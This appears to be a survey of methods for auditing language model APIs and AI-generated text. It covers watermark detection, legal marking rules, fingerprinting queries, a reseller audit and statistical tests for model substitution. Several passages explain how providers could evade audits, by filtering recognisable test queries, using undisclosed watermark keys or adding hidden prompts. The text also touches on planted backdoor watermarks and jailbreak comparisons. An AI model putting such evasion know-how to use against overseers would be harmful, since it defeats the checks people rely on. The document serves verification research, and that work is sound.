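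Wang and colleagues' method seems to cope better with editing than VOW does. They report an average score of 0.98 for green-list marks across six kinds of edit, including paraphrasing by another model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. VOW detected fewer than 10% of marked texts after a paraphrase.

TTP-Detect also shifts the need for trust without removing it. The laboratory has to trust that the switch applies the same watermark as the provider's public product, since a dishonest provider could supply samples with a different one. Everyone else has to trust the laboratory, which trained the model that produces the verdict.

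### Text that never carried the mark

Suppose the chatbot did write the tap-water message, but the provider's software never watermarked it. The provider could give a valid PVMark proof that the message contains about 100 green tokens. An auditor using VOW would get a similar count. A public-key detector would find no signature, and TTP-Detect would probably group the message with the unwatermarked samples. All four methods would have worked correctly, but their results would support the provider's false denial.

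A negative result is stronger evidence that a text came from somewhere else if the provider marks more of its output. If the provider marks every answer, VOW would miss 0.6% of the provider's unedited 200-token texts. A negative result would then be about 170 times as likely for someone else's text as for the provider's. If the provider marks only half its answers, the ratio falls to about two.

The published record includes the provider's promise about which outputs it will mark. Luan and colleagues don't claim that VOW shows whether the provider keeps this promise, but they suggest testing it by sampling. If a provider left one answer in ten unmarked, a sample of 100 answers of 200 tokens each would include about ten without a detectable mark. If it marked everything, the sample would include fewer than one on average. This check relies on the same-service assumption, so it would miss a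 provider that marks everything it sends to auditors but leaves some other customers' answers unmarked.

A second, undisclosed key causes the same problem. The commitments in PVMark and VOW fix the key that the provider uses for detection, but not the software that writes the answers. A provider could commit to one key, mark some customers' answers with another, and then truthfully prove that detection with the committed key finds no watermark in those answers. It could do the same with a public-key watermark by signing with an undisclosed key.

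TTP-Detect might do better here, because some of its measurements may not depend on the key. A green-list bonus makes the model choose less likely words whichever key the provider uses, and the laboratory's scoring model may detect this. But Wang and colleagues list only one key for each green-list scheme they tested, so it is unclear how well their detector would recognise a watermark made with a different key.

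An auditor could demand that providers declare every key they use, and then test the text against all of them. Phan and colleagues warn that this increases false alarms, because each extra key is another chance for unmarked text to match by luck. With 1,000 keys and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per key, about 1% of unmarked texts would match at least one key. An auditor testing many keys needs a stricter threshold, and therefore longer texts.

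### What the law requires, and whom it trusts

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video, and to make sure that the content is detectable as artificially generated. The Council of the EU (2026) approved amendments to the Act on 29 June 2026, and they took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

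The extension to 2 December applies only to systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Newer systems had to comply immediately. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the extension covers only the marking duty, not the Act's other transparency rules, such as those for systems that interact directly with people.

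The European Commission published the final version of the voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026, according to its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

Article 50(2) thus relies on providers to mark their output and make the marks detectable, under the supervision of public authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments expanded the enforcement role of the European Commission's AI Office. AKOS says that national authorities supervise providers instead in certain exceptions.

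California gives the public a more direct role. Its AI Transparency Act, operative since 2 August 2026, requires large providers to offer a free detection tool that anyone can use. But Luan and colleagues say this duty covers only images, video and audio, so it wouldn't help with the tap-water message. People could check a disputed video themselves, but they would have to trust the provider's tool.

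If a European provider's chatbot wrote the message and the software left it unmarked, the provider may have broken Article 50(2). To prove a breach, a regulator would first need to show that the chatbot wrote the message. Without a watermark, that would take other evidence, such as the provider's own records of the conversation.

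## Recognising a model by its answers to chosen questions

Even without a watermark, an auditor can learn a lot about a model by asking it questions whose answers they already know. The best questions depend on what the auditor wants to find out.

In 2018, Adi, Baum and colleagues proposed a way for developers to prove ownership of a stolen model. The developer trains a harmless backdoor into the model, so that it gives peculiar answers to a few secret inputs, and can then look for those answers in a suspected copy. The backdoor has to survive fine-tuning and compression, because a thief might try both. An altered model should therefore still give the secret answers, which makes the backdoor a poor way to check whether a provider has fine-tuned or compressed a model.

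To check a model's integrity, an auditor needs questions whose answers change as soon as anyone alters the weights. Some developers train a fragile watermark into the model, a mark designed to break when the weights change. Others leave the model as it is and search for inputs whose answers are unusually sensitive to such changes.

A customer who only wants to know which language model is behind an API needs a less strict test. Its questions should get different answers from different models but consistent answers from the same model, even if an honest provider runs that model on other hardware or with another system prompt.

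### Questions that break when a model changes

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers a customer who trains an image classifier and pays a cloud company to run it. The company could save money by running a compressed copy, and the customer might never notice. One compression method made a well-known classifier 49 times smaller and reduced its accuracy by only 0.33%. Asking the company for a hash of the weights wouldn't help, because the company could send the hash of the original file.

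The customer still has the original model and can use it to find inputs that are sensitive to changes in the weights. Suppose the model gives one photo a probability of 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog", and gives another photo 0.51 and 0.49. A change to the weights that lowers the raw cat score, before it is converted to a probability, by 0.05 leaves the first photo at about 0.99 but changes the second photo's label to "dog", so the second photo is a much better test of whether anyone has changed the weights.

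Such photos are rare, so the customer makes them. Software adjusts the pixels step by step, rather than the weights as in training, to make the output more sensitive to small changes in the weights. The customer records the original model's answers to the finished images, then sends the images to the cloud company and compares the answers it returns with the recorded ones. He and colleagues report detecting more than 99% of alterations with fewer than ten queries.

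*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea for people who can't see the weights. Its software compresses an image into a short code, adds noise to the code and turns it back into an image. It keeps images that look natural and lie close to the point where the model's label changes. An independent server stores these with the correct labels. A customer sends about seven of them to the provider, and a single wrong label counts as tampering.

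Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, measured how much more sensitive such images are than ordinary ones. They altered image classifiers in six ways, including fine-tuning, quantization and planted backdoors. On average, an alteration changed the labels of 7.1% of ordinary images and 29.4% of PublicCheck images. If each image were an independent trial, seven ordinary images would expose an alteration 40% of the time, and seven PublicCheck images would expose one 91% of the time.

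An honest provider can return a wrong label. If the model scores two labels for a picture at 0.51 and 0.49, its answer might change on a different kind of processor that rounds numbers differently. A careful auditor would therefore wait for several wrong labels before accusing the provider.

### The fingerprinting paradox

Sensitive images are useful only under the same-service assumption, because a filtering provider could send any test images it recognises to the original model. VerIDeep and PublicCheck try to prevent this by making their test images look ordinary. Hoque and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because the images' sensitivity itself makes them distinguishable.

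Their argument starts from the probability that an alteration changes an image's label. Let Δ be the average of this probability for test images minus the average for ordinary images. They prove that the best possible method of telling the two groups apart has a balanced accuracy of at least

(1 + |Δ|)/2.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of test images that the provider recognises and the share of ordinary images that it does not mistake for test images. Guessing scores 50%. The proof works because two groups of images cannot be statistically identical if their labels change at different rates. If an auditor makes the test images more sensitive, Δ increases, and so does the minimum accuracy that a provider could achieve.

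For the five methods measured, Δ ranged from 0.06 to 0.42, so the guaranteed balanced accuracy was between 53% and 71%. A provider that did no better than 53% could hide very little. The experiments are more worrying for auditors, because when Hoque and colleagues built recognition software for the specific method an auditor was using, it detected between 96% and 100% of the test images on average and wrongly flagged at most 5% of ordinary images.

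This can make sensitive images much less efficient than ordinary ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels, an auditor needs about 30 images from the most sensitive method if the provider isn't looking for them, but over 700,000 if the provider filters out the images it recognises. With filtering, the best of the sensitive-image methods needs 2,589 images, while an auditor who sends ordinary images needs 221.

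Keeping the method secret helps. Software that had never seen PublicCheck images recognised 54% of them on average. In the auditor's best case, 66 PublicCheck images were as informative as 221 ordinary ones, even after filtering. Hoque and colleagues also designed images that were harder to recognise, but these changed label only 7.2% of the time, hardly more often than ordinary images did.

Their results also suggest that sensitivity is only part of the problem. A later version of VerIDeep's method had the smallest Δ, yet the software recognised 99.8% of its images. Most of what made these images recognisable must have come from how the method makes them, and a better method might avoid this. The theorem would still apply, but at a Δ of 0.06 it guarantees the provider very little.

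Two methods from 2025, ESF and RESF, apply sensitive queries to language models. Hoque and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so it isn't clear how badly the paradox affects these methods.

### Asking a model its name

A language model's customers usually just want to know whether the model answering is the one they paid for. They can ask it, but Cai and colleagues found that false system prompts made the replies much less reliable. A model bases its reply on everything in the conversation, including the system prompt, so if the provider's prompt says that the model is Claude Opus 4.6, the model will probably repeat that. An honest provider can also fail the test, because its model may have picked up another model's name from its training text.

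Giving a model a false name has much less effect on its answers to factual questions. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 15 other models a system prompt stating that they were Claude Opus 4.6, then asked each at least 100 factual questions. Every model's answers still matched its earlier answers closely enough to pass their test. An auditor should therefore ask questions whose answers a provider can't change just by adding a sentence to the system prompt.

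### One-word answers

When asked to choose at random, language models tend to favour certain answers, and different models favour different ones. Bruckner asked each model 30 times to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. He then asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, on topics such as numbers, colours, animals and cities. The 326,047 answers cost him about $34.

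To compare two models, he measures the distance between their answer distributions P and Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q).

M is the average of P and Q, and H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. For the two models in the earlier coin example, it is only 0.07. Bruckner gets a clearer signal by averaging the divergence over all 40 combinations of question and language. This average is typically 0.14 between two batches of answers from the same model and 0.46 between batches from two different models.

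An auditor collects one batch of answers from a trusted endpoint and another from the suspect, and rejects the suspect if the distance between the two batches exceeds a threshold. With about 600 one-word answers from the suspect, the threshold can be set so that the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine endpoints and wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors. With 120 answers, both error rates are 10.6%.

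These rates are good enough for screening but not for an accusation. Suppose 10 of 100 endpoints serve the wrong model. The longer test would catch about nine of them and also flag six or seven honest ones, so about four in ten accusations would be false.

The actual false positive rate may well be higher, because Bruckner estimated it by comparing each model's answers with more answers from the same collection run. When he compared the same model at two providers, the typical distance rose from 0.14 to 0.23. In 10 of 34 such comparisons, the two providers' answers were further apart than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Some of those providers may have substituted a model, but updated weights or disclosed quantization could produce the same result.

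The distances can also show where a model came from. One endpoint, sold as a company's own flagship, was 0.14 from an open Qwen model, about as close as two batches from the same model. This suggests that the two models share an origin, but not that anyone broke an agreement. Further training can erase the resemblance. For example, an Nvidia model built on Llama gave answers closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. The test can't be used on models that always reason before answering, because it relies on the model's immediate response.

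### Facts a model barely knows

Fang and colleagues ask about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. GPT-5.4 reliably answers 126 °C. The answer can be wrong, as long as the model keeps giving it and other models don't.

Questions about moderately obscure facts work better for telling models apart than easier or harder ones. In a trial with four models, the reference model repeated its own answers to these questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave the same answers only 44% to 79% of the time. On common facts, the other models matched the reference model's answers at least 78% of the time, which made the models hard to tell apart. On very obscure facts, the reference model repeated its own answers less than half the time.

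The auditor first gets the reference model to propose facts, then asks about each one several times with different settings and keeps the questions it answers consistently. Next, the auditor asks the surviving questions again and counts how often the model disagrees with its recorded answers. From this count they calculate p₀, a cautious upper estimate of the model's true rate of disagreement, at 99% confidence. Finally, they put the same n questions to the suspect endpoint and count its disagreements, k. They flag the endpoint if

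P(X ≥ k) < 0.05, where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀).

For GPT-5.4, 317 questions remained, and the model's own answers differed on about five of them. That makes p₀ about 4.1%, so the auditor would flag an endpoint with 20 or more disagreements. The calculation assumes the answers are independent, but the auditor sends questions in groups of ten, so one fault could affect a whole group.

In March 2026, Fang and colleagues had between 105 and 681 questions for each of 16 models. They flagged all 155 tested substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price range, and none of the 16 honest endpoints they tested. In September they repeated the tests of honest endpoints with new questions for 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, and again flagged none. An audit of Astra cost about $0.67, not counting question preparation.

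The test produced no false positives in 44 trials, which is encouraging, but a test with a false positive rate of 6.6% would still produce none in 44 independent trials about 5% of the time. However, in 80 trials with altered system prompts and added material, the test wrongly flagged two endpoints, both serving the same small budget model. In a separate trial, it wrongly flagged a genuine model whose system prompt told it to give approximate answers.

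Old reference answers can also mislead an auditor. All 16 models still matched their reference answers after seven weeks. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 of them after about six months, ten still matched. GLM-5 did not, because its rate of disagreement with its original answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor who hadn't refreshed the questions would have accused an honest GLM-5 provider of cheating.

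The test tolerates small changes to a model, which protects honest providers but also means it misses some substitutions. It flagged none of nine endpoints serving quantized versions of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. This may be good enough for a customer who only wants to rule out a much cheaper model, but one who has paid for full precision needs a more sensitive test.

### An audit of unofficial resellers

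Many researchers can't buy access to leading models directly, because of where they live or what it costs. Some use unofficial resellers, which *Real Money, Fake Models* calls shadow APIs. To see how common this was, the audit team checked papers from two major 2024 conferences. They found 92 projects whose public code used a language model API, and 21 of these used at least one unofficial reseller. The team then searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, for other projects that used the same resellers' web addresses, and repeated the search each time they found a new address.

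The team's final list had 17 services and 187 papers that had used them, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who didn't properly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed before the team wrote up its results.

The team chose three popular services to test in depth. Between September and December 2025, it compared eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, 24 endpoints in all, with the same models on the official APIs.

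Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a legal test, the resellers' versions scored at least 40 percentage points lower than the official version. On competition mathematics, one reseller's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower. Another reseller, however, averaged less than three points below the official APIs on mathematics and science.

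The models' safety also differed between the official APIs and the resellers. The team tried several jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, and had another model grade how harmful the answers were. With one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 at one reseller. A safety researcher who relied on these resellers could have judged a model safer or more dangerous than it was.

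To identify the models, the team used LLMmap, a tool that asks chosen questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. Another three matched the right one, but their answers were unusually far from the official API's. Two resellers' GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one reseller's GPT-4o-mini resembled the even smaller Qwen2.5-7B. A two-sample test, which compares two sets of answers directly, broadly supported these findings.

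How strong the evidence from the eleven mismatches is depends on how often LLMmap wrongly flags honest endpoints. In the team's own trial, on endpoints whose models the team knew, this happened 3% of the time. At that rate, LLMmap should flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average. But when Fang and colleagues tried LLMmap on 16 honest endpoints, it flagged five. At that rate, it would flag eleven or more of 24 honest endpoints about one time in ten.

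The lower rate seems closer to the truth for this audit. LLMmap correctly identified all eight official endpoints, and Fang and colleagues were testing it as a competitor to their own method. Even so, some of the matches look doubtful. One reseller's GPT-5-mini matched the full GPT-5, a substitution that would not save the reseller money. The two GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only two to eight points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, much closer than one would expect from such a small model. The matches are better evidence that an endpoint differed from the official one than of which model it was running.

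A correct match didn't guarantee good answers either. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, including on the endpoints that did badly on the medical exam. The team suggests that the resellers were running the right model with its reasoning turned off or sharply limited, which would save money without changing the fingerprint.

Across the 24 endpoints, the team also found no clear relationship between a reseller's price and how much accuracy its customers lost. Price may still be informative when one reseller offers several price tiers. Fang and colleagues audited seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and flagged the cheaper version on five platforms but the more expensive one on only one.

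The audit doesn't show that any reseller meant to cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* uses "deceptive model claim" for an endpoint whose fingerprint matches a different model from the one advertised, but states that this doesn't establish the operator's intent. The resellers don't disclose where they get their access, and a supplier could have switched models without their knowledge. On the medical exam, all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the official API on between 49.57% and 49.65% of questions. A shared supplier or setting might explain why these figures are so close, but the team couldn't establish the cause. It didn't ask the resellers, because they might have changed their services in response.

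The findings don't apply to the 14 services that the team didn't test in depth, and they don't show that the results in the 187 papers are wrong. The team kept the papers anonymous and doesn't accuse their authors of misconduct, since no norm required them to check their endpoints. But those authors may not know which model produced their data, and they can't ask four of the services, which no longer exist.

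## Comparing an API's outputs with a trusted copy

An auditor who can run the claimed model themselves can send ordinary prompts, rather than carefully chosen questions, to their own copy and to the API, then test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. In principle, this can detect any change that affects the answers, including the quantization that Fang and colleagues' factual questions failed to reveal.

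A language model has an enormous number of possible answers. Two people who each ask the same model for 100 paragraphs will probably get 200 different paragraphs, so the auditor needs a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on exact duplicates.

### Counting matching words

The test in Gao and colleagues' model equality testing counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Statisticians call this count a Hamming kernel. The auditor averages it over pairs of answers to the same prompt and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

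MMD = (average matches between two reference answers) + (average matches between two API answers) − 2 × (average matches between a reference answer and an API answer).

If the API serves the reference model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as the reference answers resemble each other, so the MMD should be close to zero.

Suppose an auditor asks for a three-word description of the sea, four times from each source. The reference model answers "grey and cold" twice, "grey and rough" once and "dark and cold" once. The API answers "blue and calm" twice, "blue and warm" once and "grey and calm" once. A pair of reference answers matches in two word positions on average, and so does a pair of API answers. The 16 pairs with one answer from each source have 19 matches, or 1.1875 per pair, and 16 of those matches are on the word "and". The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.1875 = 1.625.

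The auditor uses a permutation test to find out whether 1.625 is unusually large. If both sources were the same model, the labels "reference" and "API" would be arbitrary, and every division of the eight answers into two groups of four would be equally likely. There are 35 such divisions. Their average MMD is zero, the second-highest is 1.33, and only the actual division reaches 1.625. An honest API would therefore produce a value this high once in 35 tries (2.9%). An auditor who accepts a 5% false positive rate would flag this API. Real audits have far too many possible divisions to check them all, so the software tries perhaps a thousand at random.

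The Hamming kernel compares answers one position at a time, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. For example, one model might answer "cold and rough" half the time and "warm and calm" the other half, while a second model splits its answers evenly between "cold and calm" and "warm and rough". The two models never give the same answer, but each word appears at each position equally often in both, so the MMD between them is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because kernels that can detect every difference need many more answers. A kernel that counts only identical answers, for instance, may find no matches in a small sample.

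In simulations, five models continued 25 passages from Wikipedia, giving ten answers per passage. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test's median power was 77.4% against watermarked or lower-precision versions of the models. These simulations compared tokens, but a real audit has to compare characters, because APIs often return only text and different companies' models split text into different tokens. Comparing characters makes detection harder. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, the character version still always caught a 4-bit copy and models from outside the Llama family. Its power was 75% against the much larger Llama 3.1 70B but only 7% against an 8-bit copy, barely above the 5% of honest endpoints it would flag.

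### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the character version to audit nine companies that sold access to four Llama models. An honest provider might run Meta's weights at either 32 or 16 bits, so they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. They also lowered the false positive rate to 1%, repeated each test ten times, and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the repeats rejected it. An audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

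Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed on at least one set of prompts. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed every test. (Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together.ai, as the paper discloses.) The coding and chat prompts led to more failures than the Wikipedia passages, possibly because outputs for those prompts are more sensitive to changes such as quantization.

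A pass doesn't show that a provider ran the weights unchanged. Only two providers disclosed changes that could alter the answers, and one of them, Together.ai, disclosed quantization. Since the test has little power to detect 8-bit copies, some of the 20 endpoints that passed may have been using them too.

Because the MMD is a distance, it also indicates how large a deviation is. Gao and colleagues write that some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. Their worked example supports the slightly weaker claim that one endpoint was about as far from the real Llama as another company's model was. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were both 0.03 from the full-precision model, and two other small models were 0.04 away.

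Perplexity may have been serving the right model at a lower temperature, which would make its answers less varied. Gao and colleagues conclude that Perplexity's answers were less varied than the full-precision model's. In samples that the paper prints, the reference model gives varied continuations of a passage about a book on horror films, while Perplexity's all give the book the same publisher and year. Gao and colleagues had requested a temperature of 1, but they couldn't check whether Perplexity used it.

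A large distance also doesn't always mean worse answers. On coding problems, differences in MMD explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints. Some pairs had a large MMD but similar accuracy because both endpoints usually failed, in different ways.

### One answer to each question

Gao and colleagues' test sends the API each question about ten times, which few ordinary customers do, so a provider that watches for repeated prompts could recognise the audit. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by sending the API each question only once and getting the repeated answers from the auditor's own copy of the model.

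The test has five steps:

1. The auditor collects 100 ordinary prompts, for example from a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.
2. They send each prompt once to the API and 100 times to the reference model.
3. They score every answer by how unexpected the reference model finds its words. At each position, the reference model orders all possible next tokens from most to least likely. A token in first place has rank 1, a token in fiftieth place has rank 50, and the answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
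4. For each prompt, they calculate r, the fraction of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. They check whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The last step works because an honest API's answer is another draw from the reference model. When ranked with the 100 reference answers, it is equally likely to land in any position. This is true whether a prompt's answers are predictable or varied, so the auditor can combine results from prompts on any subject. A cheaper model that uses words to which the reference model gives low probability would produce too many values near 1, while secretly lowering the temperature would produce too many near 0.

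To measure unevenness, the auditor sorts the n values from smallest to largest and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²,

where rᵢ is the i-th smallest value and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would be if the values were perfectly even. With four prompts, those places are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Values of 0.15, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 give an ω² of 0.02. Values of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, which an honest API would exceed less than 5% of the time.

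Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using 100 API answers for each and a false positive rate of 5%. They varied the altered model's share of the answers from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that flagged 5% of endpoints at random would score 0.05.

| Alteration | Rank test | Model equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
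| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hidden system prompts that disable safeguards | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

The rank test was better at detecting 4-bit copies and hidden prompts, though its lead on Llama was negligible. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies. Using more prompts would help, but small differences take many prompts to detect. Zhu and colleagues show that the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the ranks' deviation from an even spread, so an alteration with half the effect on the ranks takes about four times as many prompts.

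Ordinary prompts make it more plausible that the auditor gets the same service as other customers, since the provider has no unusual questions to look for. But a provider could still recognise the auditor's account, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test a provider that knows exactly how the test works. The test also needs a lot of local computing, even though it makes few API calls. A standard audit needs 10,000 answers from the reference model, which are easy to generate with a model of 9 billion weights but expensive with one of 405 billion.

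### How honest copies come to differ

All these calculations assume that an honest API draws its answers from exactly the same distribution as the reference model, which is rarely true in practice. When Zhu and colleagues moved a model from one type of Nvidia processor to another, the rank test flagged the unchanged model in 6% to 9% of trials and the model equality test flagged it in 8% to 14%, although both were designed to do so in only 5%.

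A trivial difference in formatting can greatly increase how often a test flags a provider. The model equality test flagged Mistral 7B on a Hugging Face service in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19%. Zhu and colleagues found that the service left out the space at the start of each answer. This moved every character one place to the left, so the answers hardly matched the reference answers at any position. After they restored the space, the model equality test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

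The auditor can't avoid the problem by removing randomness. Cai and colleagues found that commercial APIs never exactly matched their own copies, even under greedy decoding. They attribute this to processors that don't always give identical results and to differences in providers' software. A rounding difference can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens the software picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the paragraph can be completely different.

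Log probabilities let the auditor see these small differences even when the words don't change. In the April 2025 version of their study, Cai and colleagues ran the same model on two types of processor and with different serving software, and compared the log probabilities of the first 20 tokens. The values differed even in this controlled setting. Commercial providers also process many customers' requests together, which may add variation. An auditor therefore has to choose a tolerance, as with text. Cai and colleagues still consider log probabilities the strongest software-based evidence, because they respond to small changes in the weights, but not accurate enough to be conclusive.

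Quantization is hard to detect because its effects are about as small as these honest differences. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7% across all the models, two 8-bit formats and four types of classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. The same approach had earlier achieved about 98% accuracy on answers from different models, and about 80% on larger and smaller models from the same series.

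Exam scores were little better at detecting quantization in the April 2025 version. The 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 33.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, higher than the original's 29.6%. The 8-bit copy of the smaller Llama 3 8B scored 15.2% in mathematics, below the original's 20.4%. But raising the temperature can also lower scores, so a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature could blame such a gap on that instead of quantization.

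Even if an 8-bit copy is very similar to the original on average, it may differ on the few inputs a customer cares about. The auditor has to decide whether quantization counts as honest variation before choosing a test, because a test that tolerates quantization can't also detect it.

### Testing against a range of honest settings

An auditor who doesn't know a provider's settings can compare the API with multiple plausible versions of the reference model and flag the API only if it fits none of them. Gao and colleagues did this with two versions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses 16 to 19. These differ in temperature, rules for excluding unlikely tokens, repetition penalties, default system prompts and precision.

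Changing the settings affects a provider's answers differently from changing the model, and the test relies on this difference. A higher temperature makes all of the answers slightly less likely under the reference model. If the provider instead sends a tenth of requests to another model, most answers look normal and a few are very unlikely.

The auditor begins by scoring how strange each answer is. The surprisal of a token is minus its log probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. At each position, the reference model's probabilities imply an average surprisal and a variance. The auditor adds up the differences between the actual and average surprisal over the whole answer, then divides by the standard deviation:

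z = Σ(surprisal − average surprisal) / √(Σ variance).

Suppose that at every position the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. A 30-token answer should contain about three of the rare tokens. If it contains eight, z is 3.04.

Next, the auditor finds the temperature that brings the average z score of all the answers closest to zero. This removes any shift that affects every answer, whether or not temperature caused it. The auditor then counts the answers whose z scores are still above 3.

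To set the threshold, the auditor simulates honest audits with each version of the reference model and finds the number of strange answers that only 5% of those audits exceed. The threshold is the highest of these numbers, which in the trials was between 5 and 8 out of 200 answers. A provider whose settings match any of the versions should therefore be wrongly flagged in at most 5% of audits.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that sold access to Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs. They tested each endpoint with short answers at fixed settings and longer answers at the provider's default settings. The highest false positive rate for any endpoint was 3.5% on short answers and 6.9% on long ones. The 6.9% rate is above the 5% target, which suggests that the pool of versions didn't fully cover that endpoint's settings, but below the 10% limit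 they had set for real providers.

The result depends heavily on which versions the auditor includes in the pool. Qwen's developer penalises repeated words on its own endpoint. When Mei and colleagues removed the versions with such penalties from the pool, the test flagged that endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits. An auditor who overlooked repetition penalties could have accused the developer of serving the wrong model.

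The 26 endpoints are only presumed to be honest. Mei and colleagues chose them using the providers' descriptions and documentation and a short check that the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting. If one had secretly served another model and passed the test, they would have counted the pass as a correct result. They excluded ten endpoints that openly used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. The test flagged one endpoint with a documented system prompt in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. The test's false positive results therefore apply to providers with fairly conventional settings.

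A wider range of honest settings also makes cheating harder to detect. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated the rank test and the model equality test over the same pool, neither had any power against a provider that substituted 10% of its answers, even with 200 API answers. API-TAIL had some power because it first corrects for the shared shift and can then use a low threshold. Its developers adapted the rival tests, so an independent comparison would be valuable. But the result suggests that some of the earlier tests' power came from assuming that the auditor knew the provider's settings.

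The pool includes quantized versions of the reference model, so API-TAIL lets many quantized copies pass by design. It never flagged the three Qwen endpoints with 4-bit weights when answers were long, and flagged them in at most 0.3% of audits when answers were short.

### Hidden system prompts

System prompts are probably the most common reason an honest provider fails a text comparison. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt of five small models. They tried a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer service prompt of about 50 tokens. Each model's weights stayed the same, so any finding of substitution was a false positive.

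The model equality test gave false positives in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank test in 8. A single space was enough to make the model equality test reject three of the five models. This is a serious problem for real audits. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% reported a number of input tokens that didn't match the model's official prompt format. In some cases, the extra tokens came from a hidden system prompt.

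AgentProv compares the models' choices of tools instead of the text of their answers. Developers often connect language models to tools, which are software functions that the model can call, for example to send an email. AgentProv gives the model a simple task and several equivalent tools, such as one each for Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and records which one it chooses. It varies the order of the tools so that a preference for the first one doesn't affect the result. The auditor repeats each of 20 tasks 50 times, compares how often the API and the reference model choose each tool, and uses a permutation test to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

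AgentProv wrongly flagged one of the 15 system prompt cases. A system prompt about customer service may change a model's wording, but it seems less likely to change its preference for Gmail. AgentProv also distinguished all 630 pairs of models in a set of 36. However, a full audit takes 1,000 requests, ten times as many as the standard rank test, and the requests follow a recognisable pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping some of the tasks private and replacing them regularly.

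On nine real OpenRouter endpoints, the model equality test flagged eight, the rank test seven and AgentProv two. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right. Token counts suggested that five of the nine had hidden prompts. The model equality test flagged all five, while AgentProv flagged only the one with the longest apparent prompt, about 25 tokens. This is consistent with hidden prompts causing many of the text tests' rejections. But AgentProv also passed an endpoint that only the rank test flagged. Wang and colleagues suggest that a difference in precision might explain that result, in which case the rank test detected a real difference that AgentProv missed.

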